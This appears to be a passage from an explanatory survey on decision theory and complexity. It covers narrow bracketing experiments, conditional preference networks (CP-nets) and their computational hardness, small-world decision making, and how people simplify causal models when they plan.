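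When gambles are independent, one kind of risk-averse investor can decide quickly and exactly. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, single out agents with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have. Their utility function has the form

u = −e^(−a(x₁ + x₂ + …)) = −e^(−ax₁) · e^(−ax₂) · …

The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so the investor can choose the best option for each asset separately. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which requires the investor to handle correlated assets too. But the conclusion about risk-neutral investors therefore depends on correlation, at least for this utility function.

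Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), replies to critics who object to judging an algorithm by its worst case. Suppose an algorithm takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and guess if it hasn't finished. This may be sensible, but the agent isn't maximising expected utility in every menu, so Camara thinks the critics should relax the definition of rationality, not that of tractability. The reply is fair, but it also shows that Theorem 1 is only about agents who maximise expected utility in every menu, so an economist whose model is right about 99% of choices has little reason to worry about it.

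Camara also answers the objection that people aren't computers. The theorems assume only that people can't quickly solve problems such as MAX 2-SAT. If someone could always maximise a utility function that is hard under Theorem 1, we could solve these problems by offering that person the right menus.

Another apparent challenge comes from standard consumer theory, in which a shopper buys the best bundle of goods that fits a budget. Finding that bundle can be intractable. But Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, proved that if a finite set of purchases is consistent with any utility function, it is also consistent with one that an algorithm can maximise in polynomial time. A record of purchases can therefore never show that a shopper is solving intractable problems.

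The two results are compatible. A finite record of purchases doesn't show what the shopper would buy in other circumstances, so an economist can always fill the gaps with a utility function that is easy to maximise. Camara's rule has no such gaps because it covers every choice between two complete gambles.

Symmetry lets us infer much more from a single choice. If someone prefers a guaranteed £1, which is equally likely to come from either of two assets, to a 50% chance that both assets pay £1 and otherwise neither does, their utility function can't be a sum of separate utilities for each asset. If their choices are also symmetric and maximise expected utility in every menu, they must be solving NP-hard problems. But no finite record of their choices can establish what they do in every menu. Camara's theorems are therefore better suited to criticising economic models, which specify a utility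 function for all menus, than to drawing conclusions about actual people.

### Do people decide one thing at a time?

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to look at two decisions together and then choose an option in each:

| Decision | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing |
| Second | C: lose $750 | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing |

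Most participants (73%) chose A and D, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C are therefore $10 better whether the person wins or loses, so economists say that they dominate A and D.

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money, and 28% of participants chose the dominated combination. The proportions were higher in a representative survey with large hypothetical amounts. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that any narrow bracketer without constant absolute risk aversion will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, independent decisions.

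The 2007 version of *Narrow bracketing and dominated choices* gives direct evidence that bracketing causes the mistake. When the researchers presented the combined outcomes, dominated choices disappeared in the laboratory and became much rarer in the survey. A statistical model of the survey answers fitted best if about 83% of people bracket narrowly, compared with 89% in the later estimate.

These experiments can show that someone isn't considering both decisions together, but not that they are bracketing narrowly. A narrow bracketer might choose any of the four combinations, and a broad bracketer, who considers the decisions together, might choose any of three. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed three experiments that could test each person for both narrow and broad bracketing. Participants made five decisions, some of which had two parts, and their payment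 depended on the total from both parts. The same part also appeared in different decisions. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way each time it appears, while a broad bracketer should take the other part into account.

In the shopping experiment, participants bought imaginary apples and oranges and earned (2/5) × (√apples + √oranges)² dollars. One decision had these two parts:

- 30 tokens to spend, with apples and oranges at 3 tokens each;
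- 24 tokens to spend, with apples at 3 tokens and oranges at 2.

A narrow bracketer buys five apples and five oranges in the first part, then four apples and six oranges in the second. The total of nine apples and 11 oranges earns $15.96. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first part and only oranges in the second, where oranges are cheaper. The total of ten apples and 12 oranges earns $17.56.

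The other two experiments asked participants to invest in risky assets or to divide money between two strangers. Ellis and Freeman matched each participant to the model that described their choices best, after adjusting for how easily each model could fit any choices at all:

| Experiment | Participants | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 99 | 78% | 2% |
| Dividing money | 102 | 75% | 10% |
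| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 27% |

Overall, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, broad bracketing 13% and an intermediate model 6%. Under stricter tests, which allowed only small deviations from a model's predictions, between 40% and 43% of participants in each experiment were consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% with broad bracketing. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers on decisions with two parts.

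Ellis and Freeman also tested whether people overlook the other part. In an online version of the investing experiment with 200 people, they told some participants to examine both parts first. The instruction made people more likely to look at both, but only two of the 200 bracketed broadly. Among participants who saw the parts on separate tabs, 28 opened both tabs before choosing in both two-part decisions, and 21 of them still bracketed narrowly.

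This is good evidence that narrow bracketing is common, but it doesn't support Camara's explanation for it. The shopping decision above has fewer than a hundred combinations that use up both budgets, so a patient person could check them all. People may be applying a habit that works well in larger problems, or they may not realise that combining the parts would give a better result. Ellis and Freeman leave the cause open. Showing people the combined outcomes worked for Rabin and Weizsäcker because there were only four combinations. For 50 decisions with two options each, the list would have about 10¹⁵ entries.

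## How can preferences that hold only in given circumstances guide a choice?

Someone can decide one thing at a time while keeping track of what each decision depends on, unlike narrow bracketers, who make each decision without regard to the others. For example, a diner might want white wine with fish and red with meat. Such preferences are partial, because they hold only in stated circumstances and leave many outcomes unranked. They can still be enough to find the best outcome quickly, even when comparing two other outcomes would take far too long.

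### All else being equal

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. As Hansson (2009) explains in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, he meant that a round table is better than a square one of about the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one. This is a ceteris paribus (Latin for "other things being equal") preference. Hansson thinks most preferences that people express or act on are of this kind.

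Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 wrote logical rules for statements such as "p is better than q". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), both took this to mean that p without q is better than q without p. Von Wright added a rule called amplification, which keeps everything else the same on both sides. If r is an unrelated statement, p must be better than q whether r is true in both cases or false in both.

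Suppose someone prefers sunshine to cloud and quiet roads to busy ones, other things being equal. A quiet, cloudy day is then better than a busy, cloudy one, because only the traffic differs. A quiet, sunny day is better still. By transitivity, a quiet, sunny day is better than a busy, cloudy one, even though they differ in both weather and traffic. But these preferences don't determine whether a busy, sunny day is better than a quiet, cloudy one.

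A single ceteris paribus statement therefore ranks very few pairs of alternatives. If ten two-valued variables describe a table, "round is better than square" compares each of the 512 possible round tables only with the square table that matches it in every other way. The statement directly ranks 512 of the 523,776 possible pairs of tables, or about one in a thousand.

It also isn't always clear what has to stay equal. A round table as wide as a square one has a smaller top, so width and area can't both stay the same. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, Hansson compares alternatives that cover the same questions, though not necessarily every question about the world. *Modal Logic for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* distinguishes "all else being equal" from "all else being normal". The second would let us compare a typical round table with a typical square one even if their usual prices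 differ.

In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (1994), Doyle and Wellman proposed such statements as a language for planning programs, which need to compare whole classes of outcomes. Researchers then looked for a way to store many of these statements together.

### Conditional preference networks

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) sets out the theory of conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net is a directed graph in which each variable's parents are the variables that affect the agent's preference over its values. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values.

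Each row of a table is a ceteris paribus statement. Suppose X is a variable, u is a combination of values for its parents, and a row ranks x above x′ given u. The row then means that

uxy ≻ ux′y

for every combination y of values for all the remaining variables.

For example, a diner might have these preferences:

- Fish soup is better than vegetable soup.
- With fish soup, white wine is better than red.
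- With vegetable soup, red wine is better than white.

These three rows rank all four possible dinners:

1. fish soup with white wine;
2. fish soup with red wine;
3. vegetable soup with red wine;
4. vegetable soup with white wine.

The two wine rows rank the first dinner above the second and the third above the fourth. The soup row ranks the second above the third, because both have red wine. The second dinner has the wrong wine for its soup and the third has the wrong soup, so in this ranking a worse soup counts as a bigger fault than a badly matched wine. The diner never said that soup matters more, but it follows because the wine preference depends on the soup.

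Now suppose the diner prefers white wine with either soup. Fish soup with white wine is still best, and vegetable soup with red is worst. But fish soup with red wine and vegetable soup with white are unranked. They differ in both soup and wine, so no row compares them directly, and no chain of rows connects them.

Such gaps become more common as independent variables are added. With ten independent two-valued variables, one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on all ten. This rule ranks about 11% of pairs with ten variables and about 0.6% with 20.

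A CP-net leaves these gaps, but it can be very small. If 30 two-valued variables have at most two parents each, each table has at most four rows, so the whole net has at most 120. Each row takes one bit, and recording the parents takes up to ten bits per variable. The total is about 420 bits, compared with 31 billion for an arbitrary ranking. The net is this small only when variables have few parents, since a variable with ten two-valued parents needs 1,024 rows.

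### Choosing with a CP-net

If the graph has no cycles, a program can find the best outcome as it does in a UCP-network, by choosing values for parent variables before their children. For the diner, it chooses fish soup and then white wine. With 30 variables, this takes 30 steps.

To see why this works, suppose the program starts with any complete dinner and changes one item at a time in this order. Each change either improves the dinner or leaves it as it was, and the program always ends with the same dinner. So that dinner is better than every other.

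Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that displays medical records according to a physician's preferences and uses the method when some values are fixed. At first, it hides a CT scan and shows an X-ray divided into regions. If a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and goes through the other variables again. It then shows the X-ray without the regions and adds a summary of the physician's notes.

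A program can also quickly sort a list of outcomes into an acceptable order. It compares two outcomes by the first variable on which they differ, again taking parents before children. The outcomes agree on that variable's parents, so a single row determines which has the better value. The resulting order agrees with every row in the net, because each row compares outcomes that differ in only one variable. This proves that every CP-net without cycles is consistent. With merge sort, ordering 1,000 outcomes takes at most 8,977 comparisons.

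But the program fills gaps arbitrarily. If the diner's two preferences are independent, a program that considers soup first ranks fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with white, and one that considers wine first ranks them the other way round. Boutilier and colleagues give a test that detects some of these gaps. Either order is possible if each outcome has the better value on at least one variable whose direct and indirect parents all have the same values in both outcomes.

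### Comparing two outcomes

A more demanding question is whether one outcome dominates another, meaning that it is better in every ranking that fits the net. For instance, an online shop might want to drop a product only if the customer's stated preferences imply that another product is better.

An improving flip changes one variable to a better value, given its parents' values, and leaves the other variables unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a net without cycles, one outcome dominates another exactly when a sequence of improving flips leads from the second to the first. If there is no such sequence, at least one ranking that fits the net places the second above the first.

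The sequence can involve variables on which the two outcomes agree. Suppose the diner now also chooses a main course and prefers meat to fish. To avoid having fish twice, the diner prefers vegetable soup before fish but fish soup before meat. The wine still goes with the soup. Is meat with fish soup and red wine better than fish with fish soup and white wine? The following sequence proves that it is:

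| Flip | Main course | Soup | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fish | Fish | White |
| 1 | Fish | Vegetable | White |
| 2 | Fish | Vegetable | Red |
| 3 | Meat | Vegetable | Red |
| 4 | Meat | Fish | Red |

Both dinners have fish soup, but the proof requires changing the soup and then changing it back. With fish soup, red wine is never an improvement, so the wine can change only while the soup is vegetable. If we switched to meat first, the proof could not continue, because meat with fish soup and white wine is the best possible dinner and no flip can improve it.

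These rules rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. They don't rank fish with vegetable soup and red wine against meat with vegetable soup and white wine. The fish dinner has the worse main course, but the meat dinner has the wrong soup for meat and the wrong wine for vegetable soup. The net doesn't determine whether two lower-level faults are worse than one at the top.

If every variable has two values and at most one parent, a program can search for a sequence of flips without reaching dead ends. It works from the bottom of the graph, changes a higher variable only when nothing below it can improve, and ignores variables at the bottom once they have the right values. This takes time proportional to the square of the number of variables. No method that writes out the flips can be much faster, because some pairs of outcomes need a sequence that long.

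When a variable has several parents, a program may have to guess which parent to change first. Suppose someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and wants a red shirt if they match and a white shirt if they don't. Starting from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, the program can reach a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt in two flips, by changing the jacket and then the shirt. If it changes the trousers first, it can't reach that outfit, because it can't flip them back to the less preferred white.

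The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. For two-valued variables, the known results are:

| Graph | Deciding dominance |
|---|---|
| At most one parent per variable, no cycles | Quadratic time |
| No loops even if we ignore the arrows' directions, and a fixed limit on parents | Polynomial time |
| No cycles, and at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| No cycles | NP-hard |
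| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues left open whether testing dominance in nets without cycles is harder than NP. An improving sequence proves dominance, and a program can check it, but if the number of parents is unlimited, even the shortest sequence can be exponentially long.

When variables have many values, the fast method for trees can miss valid sequences. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, identify a class of nets that avoids this problem. In their example, an online trader wants high prices when selling and low prices when buying, and prefers a cheque for up to $50 and a credit card above that. The price can take 1,000 values, but the payment preference depends only on whether it exceeds $50, so a program comparing two outcomes needs to consider only two prices. If every variable works like this, deciding dominance is no harder than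 for two-valued variables with the same graph.

### Why comparing outcomes is like planning

Some natural preferences need a graph with cycles. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. As in the earlier example that fits no UCP-network, neither choice can come first, because each depends on the other. These preferences are consistent, but they don't rank the two matching dinners against each other.

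Other cycles are contradictory. Suppose a room's walls and curtains can each be white or blue, and a decorator wants the curtains to match the walls but the walls to contrast with the curtains. If both start white, it is better to change the walls to blue, then the curtains to blue, then the walls back to white, and finally the curtains back to white. No ranking fits these preferences, because each change improves the room but the last one returns it to how it started.

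Goldsmith and colleagues use a connection with planning to show that deciding dominance and checking consistency are both PSPACE-complete. In STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems, each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. Boutilier and colleagues had noticed that an improving flip works like an action. For example, the row "with vegetable soup, red wine is better than white" becomes the action "if the soup is vegetable and the wine is white, switch to red". A plan that leads from one dinner to another is then an improving sequence, so planning programs can decide dominance.

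Goldsmith and colleagues prove that dominance is hard by turning planning problems into preferences. Suppose a robot can open a door if it is unlocked. This action becomes the rule "if the door is unlocked, open is better than closed". Once every action has become a rule, the goal dominates the starting state exactly when a plan exists. Tom Bylander had proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

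An action may have several effects, but a flip changes only one variable. For example, when the robot carries a box into the kitchen, the locations of both the robot and the box change. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore add a variable for each action that records whether it is under way. The action switches this variable on, produces its effects one at a time, then switches the variable off. No other action can start while the variable is on.

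For consistency, they need a planning problem in which no state can recur, so they add a counter that goes up with every action. With n two-valued variables there are only 2ⁿ states, so the shortest plan has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions, and n extra variables are enough to count them. They also add an action that leads from the goal back to the starting state and resets the counter. The rules now contain a loop exactly when a plan exists, so a program that could check consistency could also solve the planning problem.

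The proof for complete tables uses variables that depend on all the others. Goldsmith and colleagues leave open whether the problems are still PSPACE-complete when each variable has only a few parents, as in the net with 120 rows. Some questions are easier than dominance. A program can quickly check whether anything dominates a given outcome by looking for an improving flip, since any improving sequence must start with one. Deciding whether a net with cycles has any undominated outcome is NP-complete.

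### When the best outcome isn't available

As with UCP-networks, the fast method can fail when there is a budget, because the best outcome may exceed it. The agent then has to choose among the outcomes within the budget.

In the earlier knapsack problem with ten items, suppose we know only that packing each item is better than leaving it out, all else being equal. This gives a CP-net with ten rows and no arrows. Packing everything would be best, but it is too heavy. One bag dominates another only if it contains everything in the other bag and more, so among the 82 bags with no room for another item, none dominates another. These include the greedy method's bag, worth 322, and the best bag, worth 375.

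A program can find one of these 82 bags easily, by packing items in any order and skipping those that don't fit. Similarly, if it has a shortlist and a net without cycles, it can put the list in an acceptable order and take the first option, which no other option on the list dominates. But showing that another option is also undominated may require hard comparisons, even when the set of preferences is short. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that when only two options are available and the net may have cycles, deciding whether one of them is undominated is PSPACE-complete, because it amounts to comparing the two.

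### Adding importance

To narrow down the 82 bags, the agent has to say which gains are worth which losses. In *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011) add statements of relative importance to CP-nets and call the result TCP-nets, where T stands for trade-offs. A traveller might say that the length of a journey matters more than the airline. If everything else is equal, the traveller then prefers a short flight with a worse airline to a long flight with a better one. A CP-net would leave these two flights unranked. Importance can also depend on context. The traveller might care more about the length of the journey when giving a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise.

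These statements are strict, so if journey length matters more than the airline, a flight that is one minute shorter is better, however bad its airline. An agent that would accept a few extra minutes for a much better airline needs either a finer ranking of the combinations or numerical values. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) uses the structure of a TCP-net to find a compact numerical function that agrees with the statements.

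Importance statements can also contradict each other. Suppose someone says that price matters more than comfort, comfort more than speed, and speed more than price. By the first statement, a cheap, uncomfortable, slow train is better than an expensive, comfortable, slow one. By the second, the comfortable train is better than an expensive, uncomfortable, fast one. By the third, the fast train is better than the cheap one, which completes a loop. Brafman and colleagues define a broader kind of acyclic graph that rules out such loops.

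*Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) notes that even TCP-nets may leave outcomes unranked. Suppose journey length matters more to the traveller than the airline, and more than the seat. These two statements don't settle whether a short flight with a worse airline and seat is better than a long flight with a better airline and seat, because each statement allows only one other variable to get worse.

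Nic Wilson developed a language that allows stronger statements, such as "a short flight is better than a long one, whatever the airline and seat". This ranks a short flight above a long one even when the airline and seat differ. Such statements fill gaps in the ranking, but they don't make comparisons easier in the worst case. Goldsmith and colleagues show that deciding dominance is PSPACE-complete in Wilson's language too, and that their results for dominance and consistency extend to TCP-nets.

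### Which rankings fit a net?

A CP-net without cycles also cannot represent some preferences that agents really have. Two variables with two values each produce four outcomes, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. Sixteen of these rankings fit some CP-net without cycles. In the other eight, the agent's preference about each variable depends on the value of the other, as with the diner who wants matching food and wine.

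The share falls quickly as variables are added. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies*, prove that for p two-valued variables, it is at most

p! / 2^(2^(p−2)).

For ten variables, this is less than one in 10⁷⁰. The result matters for elections that settle several linked questions, such as whether a town should build a swimming pool and whether it should build a tennis court. Earlier methods held a vote on each question in turn, which works only if every voter's preferences fit a graph without cycles and the same order of questions suits everyone.

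Real preferences aren't random, so such nets may still fit many people. Every ranking fits some CP-net if cycles are allowed. But the tables may then be very large, because each variable's preference may depend on all the others. The fast method for finding the best outcome also no longer applies.

### Learning a CP-net from comparisons

A program can learn some CP-nets by asking surprisingly few questions. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) gives a method for two-valued variables with at most one parent each. It needs at most

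2n + e·log₂(n)

answers, where n is the number of variables and e is the number of arrows. For 30 variables, that is about 200 questions, or less than four minutes at one question a second, compared with nearly a thousand years for an arbitrary ranking.

The formula adds up the questions the user answers about each variable. For the wine, for example, the user first compares red and white with every other variable at its first value, then with every other variable at its second. If the answer changes, the wine has a parent, because only its parent can reverse the preference. To find the parent, the program switches half of the other variables and asks again. The new answer shows which half contains the parent, and the program keeps halving the candidates until one is left. The total is therefore two questions per variable plus about log₂(n) per arrow.

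An earlier method, by Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini, can handle several parents per variable, but users must also check a complete proposed net and point out an error if there is one. For nets with at most one parent per variable, the newer method removes this check and halves the number of comparisons.

Both counts hold only if the answers are correct. In the halving procedure, a single mistake can lead the program to the wrong parent. The program also requires that no variable has two parents, so it could misrepresent the preferences of someone whose choice of shirt depends on both jacket and trousers.

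These methods recover whatever dependencies a person's preferences have. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) instead addresses which dependencies someone's values should have, given what causes what. In a CP-net, the values of a variable's parents determine the preference over that variable, while in a causal graph, the values of its children, which are its effects, determine it. For example, someone who takes a medicine only to get well has no further reason to care whether they took it once their health is settled.

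## How does an agent decide which variables to consider?

Every method described so far starts from a list of variables. A CP-net can rank dinners by soup and wine only after somebody has decided that soup and wine matter and the colour of the plates doesn't. Real situations don't come with such a list, and an agent that tried to consider everything would again have to rank an astronomical number of histories.

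### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, who derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, contrasted two proverbs: "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that an agent is in a small world if it can always consider the possible consequences of its choices before acting, and in a large world if it can't consider some of them until they arise. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds.

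*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) discusses one of Savage's small worlds. John is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check it.

Suppose the egg has a 10% chance of being rotten. A six-egg omelet is worth 10 to John, a five-egg omelet 8 and no omelet 0, and washing the saucer costs him 0.5. He should use the saucer. But John hasn't thought about his bus. There is a 20% chance that it comes early, in which case washing the saucer makes him miss it and costs him another 5. Once he includes the bus, he should break the egg straight into the bowl:

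| Act | Expected utility without the bus | Expected utility with the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Break the egg into the bowl | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Use the saucer | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Throw the egg away | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The philosopher James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), treats preferences in a small world as estimates of the preferences the agent would have if it considered everything. John's estimate was wrong because he gave washing up a cost of 0.5, when its average cost is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5. With the right average, he gets 8.3 for the saucer without mentioning the bus. In general, if s is a state in the small world and t is a detail that it leaves out, the small world gives the right answer when the utility of act a in state s is

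ū(a, s) = Σₜ P(t | s)·u(a, s, t).

John doesn't need to list everything that could go wrong to get this average. He may have learned from experience that washing up in the morning tends to leave him about 1.5 worse off. But if he has no such experience, he can't check the average without thinking about the details he wanted to leave out.

These averages also cause a problem for Savage's theory, in which a consequence must have the same utility in every state. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and would value a new umbrella at 10 if it rains and at 1 if it doesn't. She would rather win the umbrella if it rains (worth 3) than if it stays dry (worth 0.7). Under Savage's method, her preference would imply that she thinks rain is more likely than not. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later said that his discussion of small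 worlds reflected his awareness of difficulties like this.

Gaifman and Liu respond by reducing what the agent has to imagine. Savage's proof requires a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that produces that consequence in every state. John would have to evaluate an act that gives him a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, provided one is better than the other and the theory covers only acts with finitely many consequences. They think a decision theory needs to handle only finitely many options and consequences anyway. Their result makes small worlds easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether John's small world should include the bus.

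*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts that an agent may change its choice when it considers more. Savage's ideal agent has already taken everything into account implicitly, so spelling out a further consideration never changes its decision. An agent can instead start with a small model and enlarge it over time, as John would if he remembered the bus while reaching for the saucer.

### Accuracy against cost

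In philosophy and psychology, the frame problem is the difficulty of finding the relevant knowledge without going through all the rest. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, study a version in which the agent's knowledge is a Bayesian network of causes and effects. To answer a question about one variable, the agent may use a smaller network that leaves out some of the others.

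If P is the full network's probability distribution and P* is the smaller network's, the best smaller network is the one that minimises

KL(P‖P*) + c(P*).

The second term is the cost of using the smaller network, such as a fixed charge per variable. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much accuracy the agent loses, in bits. For a question about X, given what the agent has observed, it is

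KL(P‖P*) = Σₓ P(x | observed)·log₂[P(x | observed) / P*(x | observed)].

In one of their examples, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and an agent wants to know whether she has her bicycle with her. If she is going cycling, she is likely to have both. But she may be wearing the gloves because she lost her usual pair. Suppose cycling and having lost her usual gloves each have a 50% chance beforehand, each cause always produces its effects, and any effect has a 5% chance of occurring without its causes. The full network gives a 67% chance that she has her bicycle. If the agent ignores the possibility that she lost her usual gloves, the answer rises to 95%, because cycling is then almost the only explanation for the cycling gloves. The loss from leaving out this variable is about 0.59 bits, so the agent should include it only if the penalty for doing so is smaller than that.

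This case is near the high end. Across more than seven million combinations of probabilities, the average loss was only 0.06 bits. Icard and Goodman also calculated how much reward the agent loses if it earns 1 for a correct guess about the bicycle, assuming it guesses by drawing one random sample from its network. Leaving out the lost gloves reduced its average reward by 0.024.

In many cases, leaving them out even helped. With the probabilities above, an agent that samples from the full network says "bicycle" 67% of the time and is right 56% of the time. With the smaller network, it says "bicycle" 95% of the time and is right 66% of the time. But this advantage comes from sampling only once. An agent that always picks the more probable answer says "bicycle" with either network and is right 67% of the time.

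In another example, the best network can be tiny even though the full one is infinite. Suppose air pressure is either high or low and has a 90% chance of staying the same the next day. Sun indicates high pressure and cloud indicates low pressure, each with 80% reliability. Every earlier day gives some information about tomorrow's pressure. But if the penalty for including each day is 0.02 bits, the agent should include at most three days. The same was true for every rate of change that Icard and Goodman tried. If the penalty is more than 0.148 bits per day, the agent should include only one day.

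They also compare the theory with Philip Fernbach and colleagues' finding that people tend to ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but not when they infer a cause from an effect (diagnosis). An agent that calculates probabilities exactly loses an average of 0.174 by ignoring an alternative cause in prediction and 0.378 in diagnosis, so people mostly make this mistake where the loss is smaller. With a single sample, however, the average loss is 0.198 in prediction and 0.044 in diagnosis. The explanation therefore works only if people come close to exact calculation. Even then, it doesn't explain why people also ignore alternatives in particular cases where this leads to serious errors.

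### Information that changes no decision

The divergence counts every loss of accuracy, including losses that don't affect what the agent should do. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, instead ask how much worse the agent's decisions become. The value of information from a set of observations O is

VOI(O) = Σₒ P(o)·maxₐ E(u | a, o) − maxₐ E(u | a).

The value of information, VOI(O), is the expected utility of choosing an act after seeing the observations O, minus the expected utility of choosing without them. If a simpler model replaces O with coarser observations Ô, the value of the lost information is VOI(O) − VOI(Ô).

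In one example, a pharmacist decides which headache medicines to stock. Type 1 of an ingredient called Reptol helps 98% of patients and type 2 helps 70%. Both types of another ingredient, Psylo, help only 1%. If the pharmacist should stock whatever helps at least half of patients, the types don't matter, because both types of Reptol qualify. If the threshold is 80%, only type 1 of Reptol qualifies, so a pharmacist who can't tell the types apart will get one of the four medicines wrong. If the four are equally common and each correct decision is worth 1, the lost information is worth 0.25. Merging the types loses about 0.06 bits of accuracy at either threshold.

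In one experiment, Kinney and Lombrozo gave 372 people problems like this and asked how good various causal statements would be in a summary for a colleague. When the types didn't matter, people rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the statement about type 1. When the types did matter, they clearly preferred the detailed statement. This supports the idea that people tolerate simplification when the omitted detail doesn't matter, but it is weaker evidence that they want it, since they rated the simpler statement no higher than the detailed one in that case. The researchers excluded another 408 participants, more than they kept, for failing comprehension checks, but they found similar patterns with everyone included.

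In an earlier experiment, participants had no decision to make. When merging two causes lost no information, 39% of them strictly preferred the simpler statement to the more detailed one. That share fell to 10% when merging lost 0.04 bits and to 2% when it lost 0.11 bits. Kinney and Lombrozo can account for this too, because the two measures coincide for an agent whose only goal is to predict accurately and whose predictions are scored by a suitable logarithmic rule.

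### What people leave out when they plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people choose what to represent in a similar way. They call a simplified representation a construal. Its value is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan according to construal c, U is how well that plan does in the real situation, and |c| is the number of causes and effects that the construal includes. Someone moving a coffee table might forget about the couch behind them. The plan looks fine in their head, but its value depends on what happens when they back into the couch.

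In the main experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. The whole maze was visible, so they didn't have to search for information. An obstacle that would block the dot is worth including, because the dot gets stuck if the plan leaves it out. An obstacle that doesn't affect the plan adds a penalty of 1 without improving it. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Dividing the 84 obstacles by participants' average awareness tended to give the same two groups as dividing them by whether the model would probably include them, with a large effect (w = 0.52).

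In a second set of mazes, some obstacles mattered for planning but were far from the best route, which helped test whether people simply notice obstacles near their route. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two possible obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model predicted how accurate they were and how confident they felt.

Two control groups didn't plan. One, with 88 people, looked at the same patterns while doing another task, and the other, with 80, followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, people had to move the mouse over obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to reveal the ones the model would include.

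This is good evidence that people focus on what matters for their plan, at least in small mazes. Ho and colleagues also considered ten other explanations, such as people noticing whatever they come across while searching for a route. Of all the explanations, leaving out their own model worsened the fit the most or second most on each of their nine measures. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to driving, where someone overtaking a car may fail to represent another car in the passing lane.

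### What people forget

A simplified representation can fail when the goal changes. Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constructing causal stories* by training people on one question and then surprising them with another. In the first experiment, 482 people in four conditions saw a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The objects were cubes or cylinders, each black or white. In three of the conditions, only one feature mattered, so that for some participants, for example, every cube switched the machine on, whatever its colour. In two of these three conditions, participants predicted 16 times whether the machine was on, then had to pick out the object they had just seen.

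Only 45% of participants in these two conditions chose correctly. Another 30% chose an object that matched on the feature that mattered but not on the other, such as a white cube instead of a black one when only shape mattered. This mistake was significantly more common than the opposite one when participants got no feedback on the last prediction (p = 0.01), but the difference fell just short of significance when they did (p = 0.06). People remembered the last object better if they had made only two predictions, or if both colour and shape mattered.

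These mistakes could come from confusing the last object with earlier ones. The second experiment used a different task. 359 people watched a cube slide down a ramp and stop at one of four positions. For most of them, the finish line lay between the second and third positions, and they had to predict whether the cube would cross it. Later they had to say exactly where it would stop. When the correct position was just before or just after the line and participants chose the wrong one, they still had a 90% chance of choosing the correct side, according to the model. The estimate was 73% for participants who had made only four predictions, although the researchers had expected no effect after so little practice.

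Both results could mean that people had learned a direct link between a feature and an answer, such as "red cubes cross the line", without any idea of what causes what. In a third experiment, with 239 people, Shin and colleagues showed only where the cube started and finished, so participants had to work out what happened in between. They report that a causal model predicted people's answers about new ramps and cubes better than a model based on direct links. The experiments give more direct evidence of what people lose by simplifying than of what they gain, such as faster learning.
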